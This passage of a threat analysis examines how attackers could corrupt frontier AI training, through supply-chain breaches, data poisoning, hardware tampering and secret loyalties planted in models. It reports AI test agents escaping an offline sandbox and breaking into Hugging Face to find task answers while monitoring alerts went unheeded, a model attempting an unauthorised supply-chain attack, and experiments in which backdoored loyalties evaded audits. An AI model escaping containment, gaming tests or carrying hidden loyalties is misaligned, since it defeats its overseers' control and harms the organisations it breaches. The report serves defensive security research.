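If a later attack would be worth 100 times as much as an attack now and just as likely to work, the attacker should wait unless attacking now has less than a 1% chance of ruining the later attack.

An attacker who waits also takes a risk, because the defences may improve. Davidson expects tamper-proof data records to be introduced. If they made the later attack 20 times less likely to succeed, acting now would make sense at any q below 20%. Davidson also thought in January 2026 that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty just by questioning the model, which would be a good reason not to try yet. The auditors' poor results in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* are evidence against this claim.

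This may change soon. Banerjee and Aarne cite the creator of Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. Claude's reported lead on about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks and METR's November review also suggest that change is near. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu used Claude to filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A loyal model in those jobs would already have the access it needed to corrupt its successor.

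The share of tasks that AI performs is a poor guide to when waiting stops making sense. A model can write all of a researcher's code while the researcher still chooses what to train and checks the results. A loyal model could reliably spread its loyalty only once those checks were rare or done by other AI systems. The evidence is not enough to predict a date, but a developer would be unwise to count on having several more years.

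An attacker who intends to wait must still prepare. Training takes months, so anyone who wants a model loyal to them in place when AI takes over the research must get access and plant that loyalty beforehand.

The argument for waiting doesn't apply to every attacker. The ByteDance intern wanted computing power that week, and the Poison Fountain activists want to damage models now. A government at war might choose a smaller effect immediately over a greater one later.

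### The lack of known cases

As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that someone subverted a frontier model and caused serious harm with it. Pliny's attack on DeepSeek R1 and the disruption at ByteDance both fell far short of that.

The lack of publicly known attacks is more reassuring if such attacks usually come to light. If each attack has a chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that *n* independent attacks all stay secret is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. With *d* at 50%, five attacks would all stay secret only about 3% of the time. With *d* at 10%, they would all stay secret about 59% of the time. The lack of known attacks is therefore good evidence that there haven't been many clumsy attacks, but only weak evidence that there haven't been a few careful ones.

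*d* may be low for a careful attack. Sabotage can stay hidden for a very long time, as the malware fast16 did. Anthropic missed one of four break-ins by its models when it first searched its records, although it was looking for that kind of incident. Users are unlikely to do better. If Anthropic's account of Moonshot is right, people sent Kimi almost 300,000 requests with no way of knowing that a different company's model was answering. A developer that found a backdoor might also remove it quietly to avoid alarming its customers.

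However, secrecy protects some attackers much better than others. A criminal who empties bank accounts through a coding assistant leaves victims who complain, and investigators can compare their complaints. If this were happening on a large scale, somebody would probably have noticed. A state that has planted a backdoor for a future war has no victims yet, so the lack of complaints is almost no evidence against such a backdoor.

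## How hard it is to gain write access to a training system

An outsider who isn't content to post text on the web and hope needs write access to something the developer trains with. How close an intruder has come is easier to judge on a ladder of five rungs:

1. Reading the developer's code or documents.
2. Holding credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open further systems.
3. Changing training data or the code that runs training.
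4. Changing it without anyone noticing.
5. Changing the resulting model as intended.

A thief can stop at the first or second rung, but the stolen material may later help a saboteur. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that leaked research secrets expose a company to better-informed sabotage.

In 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP reached the second rung at companies that train AI models or supply data for them. It did this twice, both times by tampering with free software that thousands of other companies install.

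### LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

LiteLLM is a code library that programmers use to connect their software to AI models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts its downloads at 97 million a month. TeamPCP got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code for security flaws. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame their own release process. It didn't hold Trivy to a version known to be safe, and it ran every step in one shared environment, where the compromised scanner could read the long-lived keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

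On 24 March the attackers used those keys to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which searched each infected computer for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers' server. These versions were probably online for longer than the 40 minutes or so, starting at 10:39 UTC, that LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* says that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, and that the public index that distributes LiteLLM blocked it at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check for infection.

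The infected companies included Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce post-training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts in June, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. In a public statement on the same day, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

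Lapsus$, an older extortion gang known for tricking people out of their passwords, at first claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The claim soon grew to four terabytes, including source code and database records (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, so it probably had some real data. But Lapsus$ may not have been the group that broke in. Researchers at the security company Wiz thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill Through AI’s* says the evidence points to TeamPCP.

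Nobody has shown that the thieves obtained any developer's training methods, although several news reports raised the possibility. Nobody has shown that they altered a dataset, either. Mercor didn't mention altered data in either statement, but it also didn't say that investigators had looked for any.

Mercor's customers seem to have treated the breach as a leak of secrets. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects, while Meta suspended its work with Mercor and later ended it. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which seems to conflict with Meta's departure unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

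### TanStack, OpenAI and Mistral, May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free software for building user interfaces. On 11 May an attacker hijacked its automated release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026). An outside researcher spotted them within 20 minutes. The malware was a worm that spread itself by stealing each victim's credentials and using them to publish altered versions of the victim's own packages.

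Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*, attributes the campaign to TeamPCP and reports that the malicious packages carried valid digital proof of origin, because TanStack's own release system had produced them. A company that checked only the origin of its software would have accepted them.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirmed that the malware had reached two employees' devices. From there, the attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and stole a limited amount of credential material. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let computers check that an app is genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates. It found no altered software, no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers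 had reached production systems or intellectual property. It did not disclose which systems the credentials could have given access to, or whether the two employees could change training code.

The attackers went further at Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) confirmed that they had infected a developer's device and published altered versions of its client packages, the software customers install to use its models. Each version stayed online for about three hours. The altered Python package stole credentials from any Linux machine that loaded it.

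TeamPCP also offered Mistral's code for sale, for $25,000 or the best offer. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group said it had 450 repositories, about five gigabytes, with code for training, fine-tuning and testing models. The group invited Mistral to bid and threatened to publish everything if no buyer appeared within a week. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its research and testing environments were safe. Both accounts could be true, since a company may well keep old or minor training scripts outside its core repositories. There is no public evidence that the attackers altered any training scripts.

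### What kept the attackers off the third rung

TeamPCP altered the published versions of LiteLLM, TanStack and Mistral's client software, and for a short time nobody noticed. But people install those programs to use a model or build a website. Nobody has shown that the group changed data or code that developers use to train models.

| Victim | What the attackers are known to have done | Highest rung reached towards training | What is still unknown |
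|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Got into some systems over a period of up to a week and downloaded data | Second | Whether they could edit customers' datasets |
| OpenAI | Took credentials from internal code repositories | Second | What those credentials could open |
| Mistral | Compromised a code management system and published altered client packages | Second | Whether they could change any training code |

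Good defences explain part of this. OpenAI isolated the two devices, replaced the credentials and temporarily restricted the release of new code, so the thieves had little time to use what they had taken. Mercor's customers were safer if they kept the work on their own platforms. Public packages also have many watchful users, and outsiders raised the alarm over both LiteLLM and TanStack. A private training repository lacks that protection, so a change there only has to get past the developer's own reviewers and automatic checks.

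Luck also helped the defenders. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware because a fault made it copy itself until it crashed a researcher's machine. Better-written malware might have kept collecting passwords for days. Some of Mistral's altered packages did nothing because they tried to run a file that didn't exist. OpenAI was unlucky. After an earlier attack, it had begun installing settings that would have blocked the malicious download, but the two devices hadn't received them yet.

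The most important reason may be that TeamPCP wasn't trying to sabotage anyone's training. Its malware collected credentials from whoever happened to install it, and the group sold what it found. The Hacker News (2026) reported that soon after the attack on TanStack, TeamPCP and Lapsus$ offered a set of GitHub repositories for $95,000. The asking price for Mistral's code was $25,000, which suggests that the code was not very sensitive, or that the thieves knew of no buyer who would pay more. That price is well within the budget RAND gives for a criminal syndicate, and trivial for a state. But a buyer of copied files would get only read access, and the victim would probably have changed any passwords in them by then.

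A saboteur with the same foothold would avoid infecting thousands of companies at once, because that attracts attention and victims start to change their credentials within days. To alter a training run, the saboteur would need access that lasted until the developer used the altered code or data, and the change could still be discovered if anyone compared it with an older copy. The breaches therefore show that a criminal group can reach the second rung at a frontier developer. A leading intelligence service could probably reach the third, and a patient criminal group could perhaps reach it at a supplier. The breaches provide no evidence that the attackers knew enough about training to reach the fifth.

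### How well developers protect themselves

Employees' devices and ordinary code repositories are easier to get into than the systems where developers train and store their best models. Developers say little about how they protect those systems, and public estimates of their security on RAND's scale are mostly informed guesses.

In her talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. A 2025 blog post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2 and includes a guess that OpenAI was slightly above that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from about May 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) say only that most developers might already be applying lower-level measures.

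If Thiergart's estimate and the one from about May 2026 are right, the leading developers gained at most one level in about a year. TeamPCP's success doesn't prove that OpenAI falls short of SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups. RAND's levels describe how well a company protects its weights, and the attackers are not known to have got near OpenAI's.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that by February 2026 Anthropic had introduced an SL4 measure that allows only approved programs to run, and had made progress on another that limits how much data can leave its network. Only the first would do much to hinder a saboteur.

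Giving contractors access can undo some of this protection. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with limited release. The group could use the model, but changing a model requires much more access than using it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. In goals published on 5 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that the world's best-resourced attackers may at some point target it, and plans research into unconventional defences. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic also recommends SL4 for the whole industry in its 2026 policy, with protection against insiders up to the chief executive.

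The most detailed plan for keeping out a determined state is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote with input from security staff at frontier developers. Their goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Unlike RAND's study, the draft is also meant to protect the integrity of models and of the data that goes into them.

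It would make the third rung much harder to reach. The developer would train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Machines on that network with direct access to the weights would run only code the developer had tested and signed. This is stricter than accepting a publisher's own proof of origin, which the malicious TanStack packages would have passed. Two people would have to authorise critical operations. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help.

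Training data is the weak point even in this design, because it has to come from outside. Thiergart and colleagues compare it to hardware, since both can be compromised before they arrive. They propose isolating all outside data until it passes automatic screening and human review, but admit that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Pre-training datasets are too large for people to check in full. A person who reads 300 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 36 million words. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is roughly 75 trillion words, so about two million people would need a year to read it once. Reviewers could realistically read only samples and whatever the software flagged, so they could easily miss 250 poisoned documents.

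### Suppliers, dataset hosts and hardware

The Mercor breach came closer to a training pipeline than any other known breach, because the company produces the kind of small, private datasets in which a few hundred bad examples could matter. If the intruder had been able to edit finished work before delivery, a developer might have trained on the altered data even if no one had breached its own systems.

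An attacker could also get hired to write training examples. Mercor says it has nearly five million experts, and each one who does this work has a little legitimate write access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human routes into AI companies as highly feasible for every class of attacker, although those experts were considering the theft of secrets. One dishonest contractor writes only a tiny part of a dataset, and other people may check that part. A group of contractors working together could write more, but they wouldn't know how the developer mixes its data or which examples it throws away.

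Dataset hosts are websites where developers download collections of text and ready-made models. Hugging Face, the best known, has had a breach. An intruder with write access to a host could replace a popular file, and everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the altered version. Digital fingerprints, which several image collections adopted after Carlini and colleagues' warning, would reveal the swap, but only if the intruder couldn't change them too. They don't help if the file was poisoned before it was fingerprinted. Developers who keep their own copies of old datasets are safer than those who download them again.

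Attackers can sometimes tamper with hardware remotely. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that works over a network. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, researchers changed the weights of a model while it was running on an Nvidia server platform. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

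The attacker first needs network access to either a small computer for managing servers remotely or a chip that handles data traffic, and certain security settings have to be off. Another researcher had disclosed several flaws in such management computers that summer, which makes the network access easier to get. Nvidia said the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protection can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible.

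Eclypsium altered a running model, not a training run, and the change would presumably disappear when the server next loaded a clean copy of the weights. During training, the same access might let an attacker alter weights that the next checkpoint would save. But controlling how the finished model behaves would be much harder than ruining the run, because a large run spreads its work over thousands of chips and the attacker would have to predict how a change to the unfinished model would affect the finished one.

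Better chips could close this route, but not soon. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep their memory private even when the server around them is compromised. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for this protection, and that chipmakers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to design, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to ask its suppliers now.

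## How far AI hacking tools widen the field of attackers

The criminals behind the TanStack attack stole credentials from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced the credentials and found no sign that anyone had misused them. A faster and more expert team might have got further. AI agents can now do much of such a team's work, so a criminal group or a smaller state may no longer need the staff of a major intelligence service to break into an AI developer.

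### The UK's hardest network test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must work through alone. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier.

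AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had a security firm help harden it and left no deliberate way in. The models' only instruction was to get the password data of the main administrator on the research part of the network.

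On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, after an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are too few to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

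AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. It also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

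The lack of defenders in the test matters more than the extra starting access. Criminals can already get a first foothold, as TeamPCP did at OpenAI through two employees' devices. But a saboteur also has to stay unnoticed, and the test didn't measure whether the models could.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, but said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest a large but incomplete advance. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

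The release of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview's success on the easier range were only five months apart. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. A judgement about which groups can break into a developer's systems may therefore be out of date within months.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

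The clearest real case involved no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and had cut them off from the internet. AI agents running on these models still got online through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into the dataset host Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks.

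An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents still ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one machine to administering several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

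Hugging Face supplies data and ready-made models to much of the industry, so a saboteur would have found this access valuable. The agents had also found, on the open internet, login credentials for 14 users who had permission to change content on the site. Yet they seem to have used their access mainly to look for answers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests.

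Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that the software it publishes was clean. But the agents did store stolen data in a public dataset repository and alter a private repository of Hugging Face's own code, though nobody merged that change into the company's software. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating the absence of any unauthorised release as proof that the agents had no write access.

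The agents came close to the third level on the scale from reading code to controlling a finished model. At that level, an intruder changes training data or training code. The agents wrote to some of Hugging Face's systems, but there is no evidence that they altered material that anyone uses for training.

The agents got even closer to training at OpenAI itself. Its research environment runs training exercises as well as tests, and the agents replaced a trusted software image there with one of their own. OpenAI found no sign that any other task had loaded it. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a group of servers that supports these exercises. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions no change to weights or training code. But a saboteur with the same control could perhaps have altered the tasks on which future models practise.

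Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses AI to sort through security alerts, and it cut off access on 13 July. The agents had been in its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI was slower to understand what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
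- In early July, the agents overloaded a server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 19 July, another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had announced the breach four days earlier.

The breach shows what such models can do against real companies, but a criminal couldn't easily repeat it. The agents started inside OpenAI's network, and those that drove the attack used an unusually large amount of computing power. They also shared discoveries across separate test runs, so many of them were in effect working on the same problem. A criminal would have to pay for the computing power to run so many agents and find another way in.

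Their noisy methods would suit a thief better than a saboteur. A saboteur who altered a dataset on Hugging Face would achieve little if the company noticed and restored the original before anyone downloaded the altered version.

### How hackers use AI

State hackers were using AI in this way before the July breach. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 operation by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The practice spread in 2026. Anthropic's threat report from that September covers suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals, and finds that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations. According to Reuters, people often supervised the attacks and left the hands-on work to the AI.

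CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has concluded AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases include Russian-aligned spying on more than 20 organisations and Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to develop ways to exploit software flaws. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic also questioned whether technical sophistication is still a good measure of how dangerous a hacker is.

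The undergraduates are good evidence that a small group can now do work that once took a specialised team, though they may have been unusually talented. The cases don't fully support the general conclusion, because Anthropic sees only the hackers it catches using Claude, and the most careful state groups are probably under-represented among them. A lone criminal may now match a typical state operation in technical skill, but would still lack its informants, legal protection and freedom to work for years without a profit.

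AI also appears to help attackers find new flaws. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that Google disrupted the first known campaign to use a zero-day that AI had developed. By contrast, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that nine leading models all failed to exploit a real, previously unknown flaw in a large piece of software in a test by the consultancy Booz Allen. OpenAI's agents found several such flaws in July, so at least the strongest models can find them with enough time and computing power.

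In December, Engadget mentioned that an AI-powered hack had disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Shutting down a service is very different from quietly changing a model, and none of these cases involved an attempt to corrupt training.

### What changes in RAND's classes

RAND's classes of attacker combine people, time, money and existing access. AI makes some of these much cheaper and hardly affects others.

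| What a saboteur needs | Effect of AI on the cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Large fall | OpenAI's agents found several within weeks |
| Labour for the break-in | Large fall | A median Zero Energy run cost $168 |
| Speed after entry | Large fall | Agents spread through Hugging Face in hours |
| Staying unnoticed | Uncertain | AISI's range had no active defenders, and Hugging Face caught the agents |
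| Knowledge of a private training process | Some fall, but only after entry | An agent can read stolen code quickly, but has to get it first |
| Patience | Small fall | An agent can watch a system cheaply, but the risk of discovery still grows each month |
| Motive | None | Cheaper tools don't make sabotage more profitable than theft |

RAND's budget for an amateur attacker is up to $1,000, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at AISI's prices. A lone professional's $10,000 would pay for 59 runs, and a criminal syndicate's $1 million for almost 6,000. In practice, none of them can buy access to the version AISI tested, because the public version has safeguards and OpenAI monitors its use.

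Faster attacks would also give victims less time to replace stolen credentials than OpenAI had in the TanStack case. An attacker with capable agents could try every credential within minutes and use any that worked to obtain more.

Syndicates (OC3) probably gain the most from AI hacking tools. They already have professionals who can gain a foothold, direct the agents and recognise a false result. Using a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but without safeguards, such a group might carry out the technical part of a break-in about as well as a leading state would in a standard operation (OC4). An amateur could probably get into a small, poorly defended supplier, but would have more trouble noticing when an agent had gone wrong.

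Among states, Iran would benefit more from AI hacking tools than North Korea, which already has highly skilled hackers. The tools might let Iran break into a frontier developer's systems, but it would still have too few people who understand how developers train frontier models.

AI hacking tools also help major states. The NCSC forecast in 2025 that AI would very probably make skilled groups better at finding zero-days if they could adapt models or build their own. Criminal syndicates may therefore remain far behind the most capable intelligence services, even if they can soon do what those services could do in 2024.

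RAND's SL3 security level is meant to stop criminal syndicates with the abilities RAND described in 2024. If syndicates can now break in as skillfully as states could then, a developer at SL3 has become less secure even if its defenses haven't changed.

AI hacking tools help attackers who will accept any victim more than those who need to reach a particular developer. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into each company, and its attempts are independent. A thief who tries 50 companies has a 92% chance of getting into at least one, while a saboteur who tries a single developer has a 5% chance. If the saboteur could change the developer's data through any of ten suppliers, the chance of getting into at least one supplier would be 40%. The real chance could be lower, because a supplier that detected an attack might warn the others. Still, this suggests that AI hacking tools endanger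 suppliers such as Mercor sooner than the developers' most protected systems.

AI agents can already attempt this kind of indirect attack. AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack without permission during testing, and found that GPT-6 Astra tried such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A criminal group or minor state now needs fewer people to reach the second rung, where it holds a developer's credentials. The third rung is becoming easier to reach, first at suppliers. The fourth requires the intruder to go unnoticed, and the tests of AI hacking haven't shown that models can do this against alert defenders. The tests also don't show whether a criminal could predict how altered data would change a frontier model.

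### When such a model will be free to download

Criminals will benefit more from the skills of the strongest models once a model with similar skills is free to download. The developer of a downloadable, or open-weight, model can't monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers met few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them just by asking again.

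In July 2026, AISI measured how far the best downloadable models trailed the closed ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the longer cyber ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

If GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview's success, these gaps give the following dates for a downloadable model of similar ability:

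| Assumed lag | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 4 months, the gap on short tasks | January 2027 |
| 7 months, the gap on cyber ranges | April 2027 |
| 10 months, the longest gap measured in 2025 | July 2027 |

April is a better guess than January, because breaking into a network is more like attacking a cyber range than completing a short task. Haigh, who used a lag of four to six months, also expected downloadable models to reach this level in 2027.

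Open models could take longer to catch up. AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether they will match the sudden jump that began with Mythos Preview. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and the leading American models 28.5. Chinese developers have also relied partly on copying American models, and Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills suggests that safeguards can slow such copying.

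Kimi K3 completed a cyber range that no AI system had completed before April, though it usually stalled well before the end. British and American evaluators thought it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it initial access. A downloadable model that can handle something like Zero Energy seems likely to appear by mid-2027, and it would be surprising if none had appeared by the end of that year.

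Such a model would be cheap to use. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run took about 73 million tokens, which would cost about $34 at GLM-5.2's price. A more capable model might cost more, but the cost would hardly deter a criminal group.

### What defenders gain

Defenders have some of the same tools, and usually get the best ones first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* describes how Anthropic, after announcing Mythos Preview, gave software companies access to it so that they could find and fix flaws in their products. Downloadable models lag the best ones by four to seven months, so these companies have about that long to fix what Mythos Preview finds before criminals can look for the same flaws with a downloadable model.

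AI can also find mistakes in how a company has set up its systems. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform, and fixed several real problems they found. But fixes help only if companies install them, and Haigh now advises organisations to install them within hours rather than days. A frontier developer can probably manage that more easily than a small data supplier, which is another reason to expect trouble at suppliers first.

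Restricted access and safeguards make the strongest models harder to misuse until then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, 26 attempts would give an attacker a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. But an intrusion requires many answers, and OpenAI can restrict an account that keeps asking.

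The safeguards sometimes also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work (OpenAI, 2026).

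Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is another promising defence. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the breach. Only whoever runs the agent can use this defence, so it could catch an employee who uses the company's own AI for sabotage, but not a criminal running a downloaded model elsewhere.

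AI could help most by reading a whole training set, which is too big for people to read. At the prices from AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro could process 100 trillion tokens for about $1.2 million, and GLM-5.2 for $46 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because agents in such tests repeatedly process the same text, which is cheaper than reading new text. But a frontier developer could still afford to have an AI system read everything it trains on. It is much less certain that the system would recognise well-disguised poison.

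## Whether planted behaviour can be made reliable, hidden and lasting

An attacker who can edit a developer's post-training data still has to get the intended change into the model. The edited examples might teach the model nothing, or something the attacker didn't want. The developer's tests might expose the change, and the next round of training might erase it. How hard this is depends mostly on how ambitious the planted behaviour is.

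### Simple backdoors and full loyalties

Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties by how often the behaviour is active and how far the model chooses its own actions. A simple backdoor is low on both dimensions, and a full secret loyalty is high on both.

| | The attacker fixes the action in advance | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only after a rare cue** | Simple backdoor: a coding assistant adds one kind of flaw when it sees a certain company's name | Password-activated loyalty: the model works for the principal once someone enters the password |
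| **Possibly active in any conversation** | Constant bias: the model always recommends one firm's products | Full secret loyalty: the model looks for chances to help the principal and acts when it expects to get away with it |

Published experiments have tested behaviours fairly similar to simple backdoors. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether current methods could produce a full secret loyalty.

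Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if it met three conditions at once. The loyalty condition is that training produces the allegiance the attacker intended. The concealment condition is that the model can hide this allegiance from the developer and other overseers. The capability condition is that the model is capable enough, and used in the right places, to advance the principal's goals substantially.

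The best models of late 2026 are close to meeting the capability condition. Banerjee expects automated AI research to be the first ability to meet it, and METR's November review suggests that models will soon have that ability. A simple backdoor requires much less capability, and one in a coding assistant that writes login code for thousands of companies could already do serious harm. The loyalty and concealment conditions are harder to judge because the relevant experiments used much smaller models.

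### Planting the intended behaviour

A frontier model can already identify China's leaders and describe roughly what they want and how someone secretly serving them would behave, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it any of this. The hard part is making the model act on this information consistently, and only when the attacker intends.

The most direct test is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger. They trained open models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views, even violently, if doing so would help the politician. In all other conversations, they were meant to behave like normal assistants.

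On new test conversations, all three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the cases where they were meant to. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% when the views would have helped a different politician. The largest model was no better or worse at this than the smallest.

However, planting the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a simple backdoor in the same 7-billion-parameter model worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty was also less dependable in unfamiliar settings. When an automated auditing program that knew both the politician and the cue held the conversation, the three models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of 20 attempts each. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker with better training data could close this gap. Even so, their models had learned one kind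 of response to one kind of user, which is much simpler than choosing a strategy on a politician's behalf.

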